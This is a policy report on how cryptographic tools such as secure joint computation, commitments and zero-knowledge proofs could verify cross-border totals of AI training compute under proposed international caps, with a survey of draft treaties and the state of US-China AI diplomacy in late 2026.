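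In February 2009, a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251. Operators could avoid more such accidents if they compared precise orbits, but many keep those orbits secret. Liina Kamm and Jan Willemson of Cybernetica showed that three servers could calculate the collision risk from shares of two satellites' orbital data. Brett Hemenway and colleagues later designed a version that two operators could run without a third party. Their basic method protects the orbits only if both sides follow the rules, but they also described checks to enforce them.

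The arithmetic is much harder than adding up compute reports, because it involves very precise fractions and exponential functions. Neither group is known to have used an operator's secret orbits. Meanwhile, several large commercial operators had taken a simpler route by founding the Space Data Association in 2009, which collects members' orbits under strict contracts and warns them of close approaches. Companies that could sue each other apparently accepted a trusted middleman, but governments have less reason to do so.

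*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that any participant may cheat. It describes a way for states to find overlaps between their lists of software flaws. States collect flaws in widely used software so that their intelligence services and armed forces can break into other countries' computers. If two states know the same flaw, it is worth less to both of them, and leaving it unrepaired endangers their own computers too. Each state writes its flaws in a standard form, encrypts them and enters them into a joint calculation. It then learns which of its flaws are on at least one other state's list, but not which state's, and can decide whether to tell the manufacturer.

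The method protects an honest state's list even if all the other states work together against it. To estimate the running time, Reinhold and colleagues used five servers with simulated long-distance connections. They ran a random calculation of the same size as the real one, so they measured the workload but did not compare any lists. These are their estimates in minutes:

| Flaws per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
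|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The times for ten and fifteen states are presumably extrapolations, since the test had only five servers. The work grows with roughly the square of the number of states. A few servers could run the computation for a larger group, but every state would have to trust the owners of those servers not to collude.

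A compute scheme could use almost the same calculation to remove duplicates. If Norway and the United States both report the 3 Norwegian units under one job code, the governments need to find the code that appears on both lists without showing each other their lists. By these estimates, the calculation would take about half an hour for five governments with 500 jobs each.

Reinhold and colleagues also built a simpler prototype, in which states put their flaws through a hash function and stored the results in a shared database. A hash function turns any text into a short string that nobody can practically turn back into the text. The prototype failed because a state could guess a flaw, hash its guess and look for the same string in its own copy of the database unnoticed. Compute figures are even easier to guess. If the Emirates published only the hash of a whole number between 0 and 99, anyone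 could hash all hundred possibilities and find the 5.

### Committing to a declaration before revealing it

None of these calculations checks whether the participants' inputs are true. Arms-control researchers have developed a partial remedy called a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A state hashes its statement together with a long random number and publishes the result. The random number prevents others from finding the statement by hashing likely guesses. When the state later reveals the statement and the random number, anyone can repeat the hash and check that the statement hasn't changed.

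Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, applied this to North Korea. The United States had asked for a complete list of North Korean nuclear sites early in the negotiations, but handing it over would give a possible attacker a set of targets. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list on the first day and reveal it one site at a time as the talks progressed.

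The escrow works in four steps:

1. North Korea lays a grid over its territory, with points about a mile apart. This gives 151,200 points.
2. For each point it writes down what is there, or that nothing is, and makes a commitment to that entry.
3. It hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single string is left. It publishes only that string.
4. To reveal a site, it shows the entry and the 18 neighboring strings on the way up to the published one. Inspectors can then repeat the hashes for that site without learning anything about the other points.

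If the United States suspected that North Korea had a site it hadn't revealed, it could give the site's coordinates. North Korea would then have to show whether the site was on the list. If it wasn't, inspectors would visit to check that nothing forbidden was happening there. Leaving a site out would therefore be risky for North Korea only if somebody else might find it.

Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would be more confident if inspectors could choose sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to start with sites that were already known. Their paper illustrates its design with sample strings, and no country is known to have used the design.

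### Keeping the declaration up to date

A list of places suits buildings better than warheads, which move and need replacement parts. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system in which the United States and Russia would each keep a "passport" for every warhead. Whenever someone moved or repaired a warhead, its owner would add an entry with the time, place, operation and people involved, and send the other country a cryptographic commitment to that entry. Each entry would also contain the hash of the previous one, so if someone changed an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one recorded in the next entry.

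With every commitment, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that the hidden entry complies with the treaty without revealing the entry's contents. In Perry's example, the treaty allows 72 to 80 hours for a train journey between two Russian sites. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, Russia can't produce the normal proof. It has to declare an exception and explain what happened, and the United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

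At agreed intervals, each country may also pick some of the other's commitments and ask to see details such as the warhead's location. The commitments don't show which warhead they belong to or how many warheads there are, though these challenges gradually reveal some of this information.

After four minutes of preparation, producing a proof took about 33 minutes, and checking one took less than 25 milliseconds. Perry tested 92 Russian and 59 American cases, all with invented data. At 10,000 updates a day, the owners would need about 260 machines like the one in the test, running continuously.

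Part of that overhead arises because neither country would rely on a hash function chosen by the other. The system therefore uses both an American standard and a Russian one and concatenates their outputs. For one typical step, the American standard alone needs over 200 times as many operations as a function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. Perry chose the slower functions because they were more acceptable politically.

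With two hashes side by side, a country would have to defeat both functions to change an old entry, but the entry would no longer be secret if either function leaked its input. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that keep all the necessary protections as long as one of the functions is sound.

### What commitments could add to compute reports

A commitment would let the Emirates lock in its figure now and show the evidence later. At the end of the quarter, the Emirati operator would compute a hash of the full log for its site and publish only that short string. The log would stay in the country. Suppose the log shows 8 units and the operator reports 5. If inspectors arrived a year later, the operator couldn't give them a rewritten log that showed 5, because its hash wouldn't match the published one.

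A compute scheme should not copy JOCONDE's practice of deleting all inputs as soon as a calculation ends. Deletion protects personal records, but it would also destroy the evidence inspectors would need. The operator would have to keep its log and random numbers for as long as the treaty allowed inspections.

Governments could also check the total against the commitments without opening any of them. Torben Pedersen published a suitable kind of commitment in 1991. The second halves of the three encrypted reports in the split-key example (34, 25 and 16) can serve as commitments of this kind. Each is 2 to the power of the country's figure, multiplied by 3 to the power of a random number, modulo 47.

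Suppose the governments publish these three numbers as commitments, and later announce the total, 12, and the sum of their random numbers, 13. Anyone can then multiply 34, 25 and 16 to get 17, and check that 2^12 × 3^13 is also 17. The total therefore matches the committed figures. A year later, the Emirates can open its commitment by showing inspectors its figure of 5 and its random number, 6.

With numbers this small, the Emirates could cheat by claiming that its figure was 4 and its random number 0, because 2^4 is also 16. A real system would use very large numbers and replace the 3 with a number that nobody could express as a power of 2.

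Separate commitments for each day would make spot checks possible. Suppose the operator understates its computing on 9 of the 90 days in a quarter. If inspectors open ten days at random and can compare them with independent meter readings, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false day. If they open twenty, the chance rises to about nine in ten, and the operator reveals only about 22% of its log.

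Zero-knowledge proofs could show that reports follow simple rules, such as that a site never reports more hours than its registered chips could have supplied. But an operator can commit to a false figure as easily as to a true one. Perry relies on each country's internal warhead database being accurate, and argues that both countries have good reason to keep it accurate, since an error could mean losing track of a nuclear weapon. An operator's billing records are probably accurate too, because mistakes cost money. But a government that wanted to hide a training run could tell the operator to keep a second, false set of records.

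### What the calculation would cost

The computation is unlikely to be an obstacle. The slowest part of ExTRUST is a type of elementary step that requires the servers to exchange messages, and the main test had about 48 million of them. Adding fifty compute figures and comparing the sum with a limit would take roughly 3,200 such steps if each figure is 64 bits long, about 15,000 times fewer. Even with protection against all the other participants cheating, the answer should take seconds, mostly spent waiting for messages from other countries.

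If the governments wanted only the sum, each holder could add its shares without sending any messages until the end. Removing duplicates would take longer, but half an hour per quarter is a small burden. Zero-knowledge proofs would take the most computing time. If a proof about a data center took as long as one about a warhead, proofs for 100 sites would occupy one machine for about two and a half days each quarter.

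Adding fifty numbers takes so little computation that governments can use the strictest and slowest security methods. A statistical office with 100 million records, by contrast, may have to accept weaker security to finish in three days.

### Whether rivals would accept the software, the hardware and the result

Software is probably the easiest of the three to agree on. In ExTRUST, each state that takes part in the computing builds the agreed calculation on its own machine, and the method exposes any state that runs a different one. Talviste expects several companies to write software for JOCONDE. Rival governments could likewise agree on a published specification and each write their own program, so none would have to run an adversary's code.

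Perry's proofs need more trust than that. The two countries need a set of shared parameters before they start, and anyone who knew the secret numbers behind those parameters could forge proofs. So the countries would have to create the parameters together, much as they would a split key.

The two projects take opposite views on hardware. Eurostat plans to run JOCONDE's calculations inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep data encrypted while the software uses it. *JOCONDE D2.1 Technology Survey and Analysis* (Pullonen-Raudvere, Kisand and colleagues, 2024) explains that the maker gives each processor a secret key, keeps a copy and later uses it to confirm that the processor is genuine. Users therefore have to trust the maker for as long as they use the system. The products that the report considers suitable, or likely to become so, come from three American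 companies, Intel, AMD and Amazon, and one British company, Arm.

Reinhold and colleagues rejected such processors for use between states because the country that makes them might build in a back door. China and the United States would presumably reject each other's processors for that reason. The chip-based calculation that the UN's scientific advisers describe would face the same objection.

JOCONDE could reduce its dependence on any one make of protected processor, because it also splits the data into shares and could use a different make for each machine. Rival governments could do without protected processors altogether. Each would run its own machine, built from parts it trusted, and use a method like ExTRUST's that protects its figure even if adversaries control every other machine. This would be too slow for some large statistical studies, but fast enough to compute a total of the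 governments' compute figures.

Whether governments would accept the result is the least tested part. Nobody lost anything when the Estonian researchers got their statistics, and a count of people with two residences wouldn't embarrass either country. Even under ExTRUST, no state has to act on a match. A government whose leading developer was over the limit would have good reason to dispute a compute total. Commitments could help settle some of those disputes, because each country could open its own figure for inspectors, but a government that didn't want the dispute settled could refuse.

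Political support so far has come from governments that already cooperate, or from only one side of a rivalry. The EU changed its statistics law in 2024 to refer explicitly to privacy-enhancing technologies, according to Eurostat, but its members already share courts and data-protection rules. The team behind the warhead system showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Perry names only American government bodies as consultants, and the Russian rules in the prototype are based partly on what retired US defense officials know. There is no public evidence that the Russian government has examined the design.

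A trial with invented compute figures would cost very little. The United States, China and a few other governments could each write their own software, compute the total on their own machines and include a fictional developer that exceeds the limit. Their officials would then have to argue about a false report, a missing key share and an unwelcome answer. This could show whether they accept each other's software and procedures, though they might behave differently if the developer were real.

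## What a cross-border total would add to an international compute cap

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing used to train an AI model. No international cap exists as of December 2026, but researchers have proposed several. Any of them would give governments a reason to add up reports across borders, because otherwise the developer in the three-country example could use 12 units when the cap is 10, and no host state would notice.

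### Which part of a cap a total can check

Baker and colleagues divide verification of an AI agreement into two jobs. The first is to check the declared uses of compute, by confirming that a model came from the training its developer described and has the properties the rules require. The second is to show that there are no undeclared uses, which requires inspectors to account for the computing at every known data center and make sure nobody has hidden another one.

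If the developer declares only the 7 units from the American operator, inspectors could rerun parts of that training and find that everything matched, and the developer would still have broken the cap. The total would help at some steps and not at others:

| Step | What governments need to find out | What the total adds |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | How much computing the developer admits to | The operators' 12, to compare with the declared 7 |
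| Checking declared work | Whether the 7 units trained the model as described | Nothing |
| Accounting for known sites | What the developer did with all its other computing | A gap of 5 units to explain |
| Searching for hidden sites | Whether there are chips that nobody reported | Nothing |
| Response | Whether to investigate, and whom | Grounds for an inquiry |

The gap alone wouldn't prove a violation, since the Emirati chips might have been serving customers.

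One of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe already uses a total for each data center. Power meters and other sensors would estimate how much computing the data center had done, and secured chips would rerun samples of the declared work. If the declared work added up to less than the estimate, some computing would be missing from the declaration. A cross-border scheme would make the same comparison for a developer instead of a single data center.

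The sensors aren't ready, though. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the methods that rely on chips and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need less preparation. Until the sensors work, a total would depend mostly on operators' own records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2025 that developers' self-reports do not replace external verification. Operators' reports are only partly external, since an operator may be the developer itself or may want to keep a large customer happy.

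### How high the proposed caps are

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements. Five include some form of reporting on compute use, while seven include a register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors. The paper lists usage reporting among the ways to keep new chips under control, not among the ways to check what a monitored site is doing.

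Four of the eight set numerical limits. Besides the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Monitoring or license required above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
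| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

The strictest ban's limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest's. The run of 12 units, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would be 120 times the limit in the Scher draft and 12 times the limit in Al Ramiah's proposal. The 3 units in Norway alone exceed both limits, so nobody would need a total to catch the run. Under the other two proposals, the run would be legal with a license. The total matters for a run only slightly above the cap, such as one of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP under a cap of 10^27.

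The speed limits make that case more likely. A limit of 10^19 FLOP per second corresponds to about 10,000 H100 chips. If it applies to each cluster separately, a cluster working at half its peak speed would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A developer who wanted to break the cap within a year would have to spread the run over at least seven clusters, each within the speed limit. Those clusters could be in seven countries, and adding up the reports would be the most direct way to notice the run. Under Miotti and colleagues' proposal, compute providers would also check their customers' identities, which would supply the names needed for the sum.

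Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether these measures are technically feasible. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and acknowledge that these may stop a scheme before technical limits do. They therefore give a proposal credit for usage reporting even if a blocking law would prevent the reports from leaving the country.

### How reporting works in the Scher draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would create an international technical body under a council whose first members would be the United States and China.

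Before anyone starts a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the responsible country has to report it to the technical body. The report includes all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility must then both approve the run in writing. The treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist when it takes effect.

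The draft also requires countries to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) in a declared facility. Each country has 120 days to submit a register of these clusters and must update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. That would provide most of the information needed for the register of sites in the three-country example.

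Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. A small unmonitored cluster such as this could therefore do a little unreported training, but would need a long time to break the ban.

The three-country example applies to this treaty if one unit is 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^25. The cap is then 10 units again, and the run of 12 exceeds it. But each country's part is at least thirty times the reporting threshold, so the developer would have to split the run into about 120 pieces, not three, to avoid reports. The draft also addresses this by treating small clusters that work together over a network as one large cluster and forbidding moving chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

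### A run in two member states

The Scher draft has no clause on how countries should report a single training run that uses chips in two of them. It requires each country to report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction." In the example, that clearly covers the American developer, so the United States would have to report the run. Norway and the Emirates might have to report it too, since the chips are on their territory.

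The draft's definition of a training run doesn't mention location. The most natural reading is that the 12 units are one run wherever the chips are, and that the cap applies to all of it. The countries could still report it in different ways:

- The United States reports the whole run, and the technical body sees 12.
- Each country reports its own part, and the technical body has to add 4, 3 and 5.
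- All three report the whole run, and careless addition gives 36.

The technical body would probably resolve this, because it would have the code and data from every report and could see that they belonged to one model. The draft also requires inspectors to be physically present at "the training facility," but this run has three facilities, so it is less clear which of them the inspectors would have to be at.

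Scher and colleagues address divided work in their rules on banned research. If a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, they hold each country responsible for its part. A similar clause on training could require the developer's home state to report the whole run and each host state to confirm the computing done on its territory.

The draft also leaves a gap for repeated training of an old model. Its limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to each run, and it does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together. A developer could do 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP of further training in each of the three countries, for a total of 2.7 × 10^23. The technical body would have to approve each run and could refuse the later ones, but a cumulative total for each model would give it a clear rule for refusing them.

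Generating practice data may fall outside the cap, because the draft defines training as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, and generating data with an existing model doesn't change any parameters. Monitors would still see that the chips were busy, since the draft has them verify total chip use at every declared cluster.

### When the figures still need protection

There is little reason to hide a developer's FLOP count from a body that already has its code and training data, which are much more sensitive. The Scher draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Those two governments would have no use for a split key that hid the Emirati 5 from them.

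The drawback is that each side would learn a great deal about the other's AI industry. American and Chinese inspectors would review the training methods used in each other's countries. The draft has safeguards, such as logging who opens the data and forbidding inspectors to take storage devices away, but Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. They also write that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

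Private totals would be more useful before governments were willing to go that far. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible staged path to their treaty. Early on, the United States and China would exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers, and notify each other of large training runs, but nobody would read code yet. With a joint calculation, both governments could then learn whether any developer had exceeded an agreed figure without exchanging usage records. With only two members, the result would have to be a yes or no, because either government could subtract its own figure from a total to find the other's.

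The smaller members might also want private totals after the treaty took effect. Under the draft, Norway and the Emirates would hand over their registers and reports to two stronger countries, with no right to see the same information in return. With a yes-or-no answer for every member, they would at least know whether someone was over the cap.

Private totals could also cover military sites, where the draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors.

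An article in Lawfare argues in general terms for using such private calculations to check compliance with a US-China treaty on AI. A compute total calculated this way would still depend on honestly kept logs.

### What rivals would reveal under other proposals

Baker and colleagues want to check models, data and code while keeping them confidential. Ideally, a developer would make its declarations through technology that protects them, and secured computers vetted by both sides would check them. A rival would learn that a declaration was true without getting the model. This requires much less trust in the people who receive the reports than the Scher draft does, but much more trust in equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet.

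Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. They thought that, with serious effort, rules on AI development in data centers could become verifiable within a few years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Harack and colleagues include chip registers, approval before training and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, but not usage reporting. Rivals would have to reveal where their chips were and allow checks on them, but no office would routinely collect each customer's hours of use. If the checks worked at every site, a separate total would add little.

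The comparison also includes *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* by Wasil and colleagues (2024), which doesn't rely on usage reports either. Its methods include inspections of data centers and chip factories, satellite images, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. A rival would see buildings and chips, but the methods in the comparison wouldn't by themselves show how one developer had divided its work among operators.

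*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. It distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. One such claim is "this developer used less than 10 units last quarter", and a joint calculation would be one way to prove it. Shih and colleagues leave open which arrangements the two countries could accept, and call for more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together, and it appeared on November 24, 2026. Their collaboration is some evidence that experts on both sides can at least work on the question together.

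According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development. The request was about developing the tools, so it didn't commit any company to showing its usage records to a foreign government.

### Who would act on a total above the cap

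A cap also needs a procedure for deciding how to respond to violations. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops at detection and leaves open what response would deter other violators.

Under the Scher draft, a country that suspects another of breaking the rules notifies that country, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council can call for an inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council can then require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

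The council decides by consensus, so a member could block an inspection of its own sites. Suppose the operators' reports put an American developer at 12 units when the cap is 10. China could ask for an inspection of the American site, but the United States could block it, and China could do the same for a Chinese site. Smaller members could get an inspection only if the United States and China both agreed.

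Scher and colleagues defend giving the United States and China this power by arguing that no agreement would work without the two countries, and they expect governments that understood the danger to cooperate. This reasonably explains why the two would join. It is less convincing about what either government would do after learning that its own leading company had broken the cap, because that government would have both a reason to protect the company and the power to do so.

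If the council cannot agree, the draft still lets a country act alone on "credible evidence" of a serious violation. As a last resort, that country could sabotage or even attack the other country's AI hardware, and the council would review the action afterward. A compute total should not be enough evidence for that, because a different assumption about utilization could move the developer's total across the cap. Governments would need to inspect the sites and identify the model before they could justify anything so dangerous.

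A total could still put more pressure on a member that uses its veto. If every member had received the same total and the United States then vetoed an inspection, the others would know what it was refusing to explain. They could restrict trade or bar the developer from selling its model in their markets without the council's consent. How much pressure they could apply would depend on how much they needed American chips and models.

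### Countries and sites outside the scheme

If the Emirates stayed out of the agreement, the total in the example would fall to 7, under the cap. To discourage countries from staying out, members under the Scher draft would refuse to sell AI chips to those that haven't joined. Developers from those countries could still rent chips inside the member states, where the reports would include them. The total would miss hours on chips that were already outside the member states or were smuggled out later. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone, so many chips could go uncounted despite export controls.

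Outsiders would also matter because they could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to reach the same level. If the United States and China both stopped, the next country might take a couple of years. A total covering only those two countries would therefore be useful for a while, but not for the decades that the draft's supporters think a halt might need to last.

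Undeclared sites inside member countries are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can still find most data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test they cite, a program searching satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. The test included only four smaller sites, so the exact cutoff is uncertain.

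Owners can also hide sites on purpose, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the data they used, 15.7 million could be traced to the company that owned them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

How much this matters depends on the cap. The following table gives the time a hidden site would need to reach each limit, using 16-bit arithmetic at half the H100's peak speed:

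| Cap | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 23 days | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8 months | 23 days | 2 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 years | 8 months | 23 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 64 years | 6 years | 8 months |

A total that shows no violation is weaker evidence of compliance when the cap is lower, because a hidden site could exceed the cap sooner. A site small enough to go unnoticed in satellite images would take years to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, so a total over the known sites would cover most of the risk. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a site that looked like a supermarket from above could exceed it in less than a month without changing the official total.

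That supports a high cap only if it would prevent what governments are worried about. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they would rather stop too early than too late. They accept that clusters of 16 chips will be hard to find, and rely on sales records, informants and inspections to find them.

Training methods that need less communication between chips would let developers spread a run over more, smaller sites. Cross-border totals would then be more important and harder to complete.

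### When the same model needs less computing

Even a complete total becomes less informative over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the model that took 12 units this year would take 4 next year and about 1.3 the year after. The developer could then train it entirely at the American site and stay well under the cap of 10.

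Governments could lower the cap at the same pace, to about 3.3 units next year and 1.1 the year after. But they would also have to monitor smaller clusters, with the minimum size falling from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 and then 2. Satellites can't find clusters nearly that small, and after a few more years ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to need monitoring. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes training more efficient. A ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips, and a compute total would not help check it.

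Progress can also come in jumps. One study they cite credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with cutting the required operations about sevenfold by itself. A cap that members reviewed once a year could be badly out of date by the next review. The Scher draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in urgent cases, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

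Recent evidence suggests that a cap at 10^26 FLOP is already too high to stop frontier models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years to better algorithms. A cap of 10^26 would have allowed these models, and most of them would apparently also fall below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea.

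Anthropic's total computing use would presumably exceed 10^26 operations at every quarterly check, although most of its models took less than that. Even at half speed, the New Carlisle site alone could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days.

Governments could instead cap all the compute a developer uses, and the cross-border total would then be the figure they needed. But such a cap would also limit the compute used to serve customers, so a company with many users would have less left for research than one with none. It might be more practical to keep the cap on training and use the total mainly for smaller or unfamiliar developers.

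Kaplan's disclosure also gives a reason to collect the figures. Public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders evidently can't infer training compute from a model's abilities. Operators' records would at least set an upper limit. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a government that knew a rival developer's total would learn something important about how fast that developer could advance, even if it couldn't tell whether any one model had broken a cap.

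### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. China announced the talks as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The United States didn't issue a matching statement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The plan became more definite in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but that mistrust and accusations of AI theft were obstacles.

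Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), the Chinese government confirmed the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words as the White House, but called the former an AI dialogue. The quoted passages from both governments describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and don't mention compute reports or limits on training.

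Bessent said on November 11 that the dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Six days later, the November talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. No result from a November round is publicly known.

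The United Nations is at an even earlier stage, with no known agreement on reporting or capping compute. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path in which the second stage includes secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and the third includes negotiations on a cap. The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel but haven't publicly settled how it will work. If they went on to notify each other of large runs, they would have to decide how to treat a run that counts as large only when its parts in different countries are added together.
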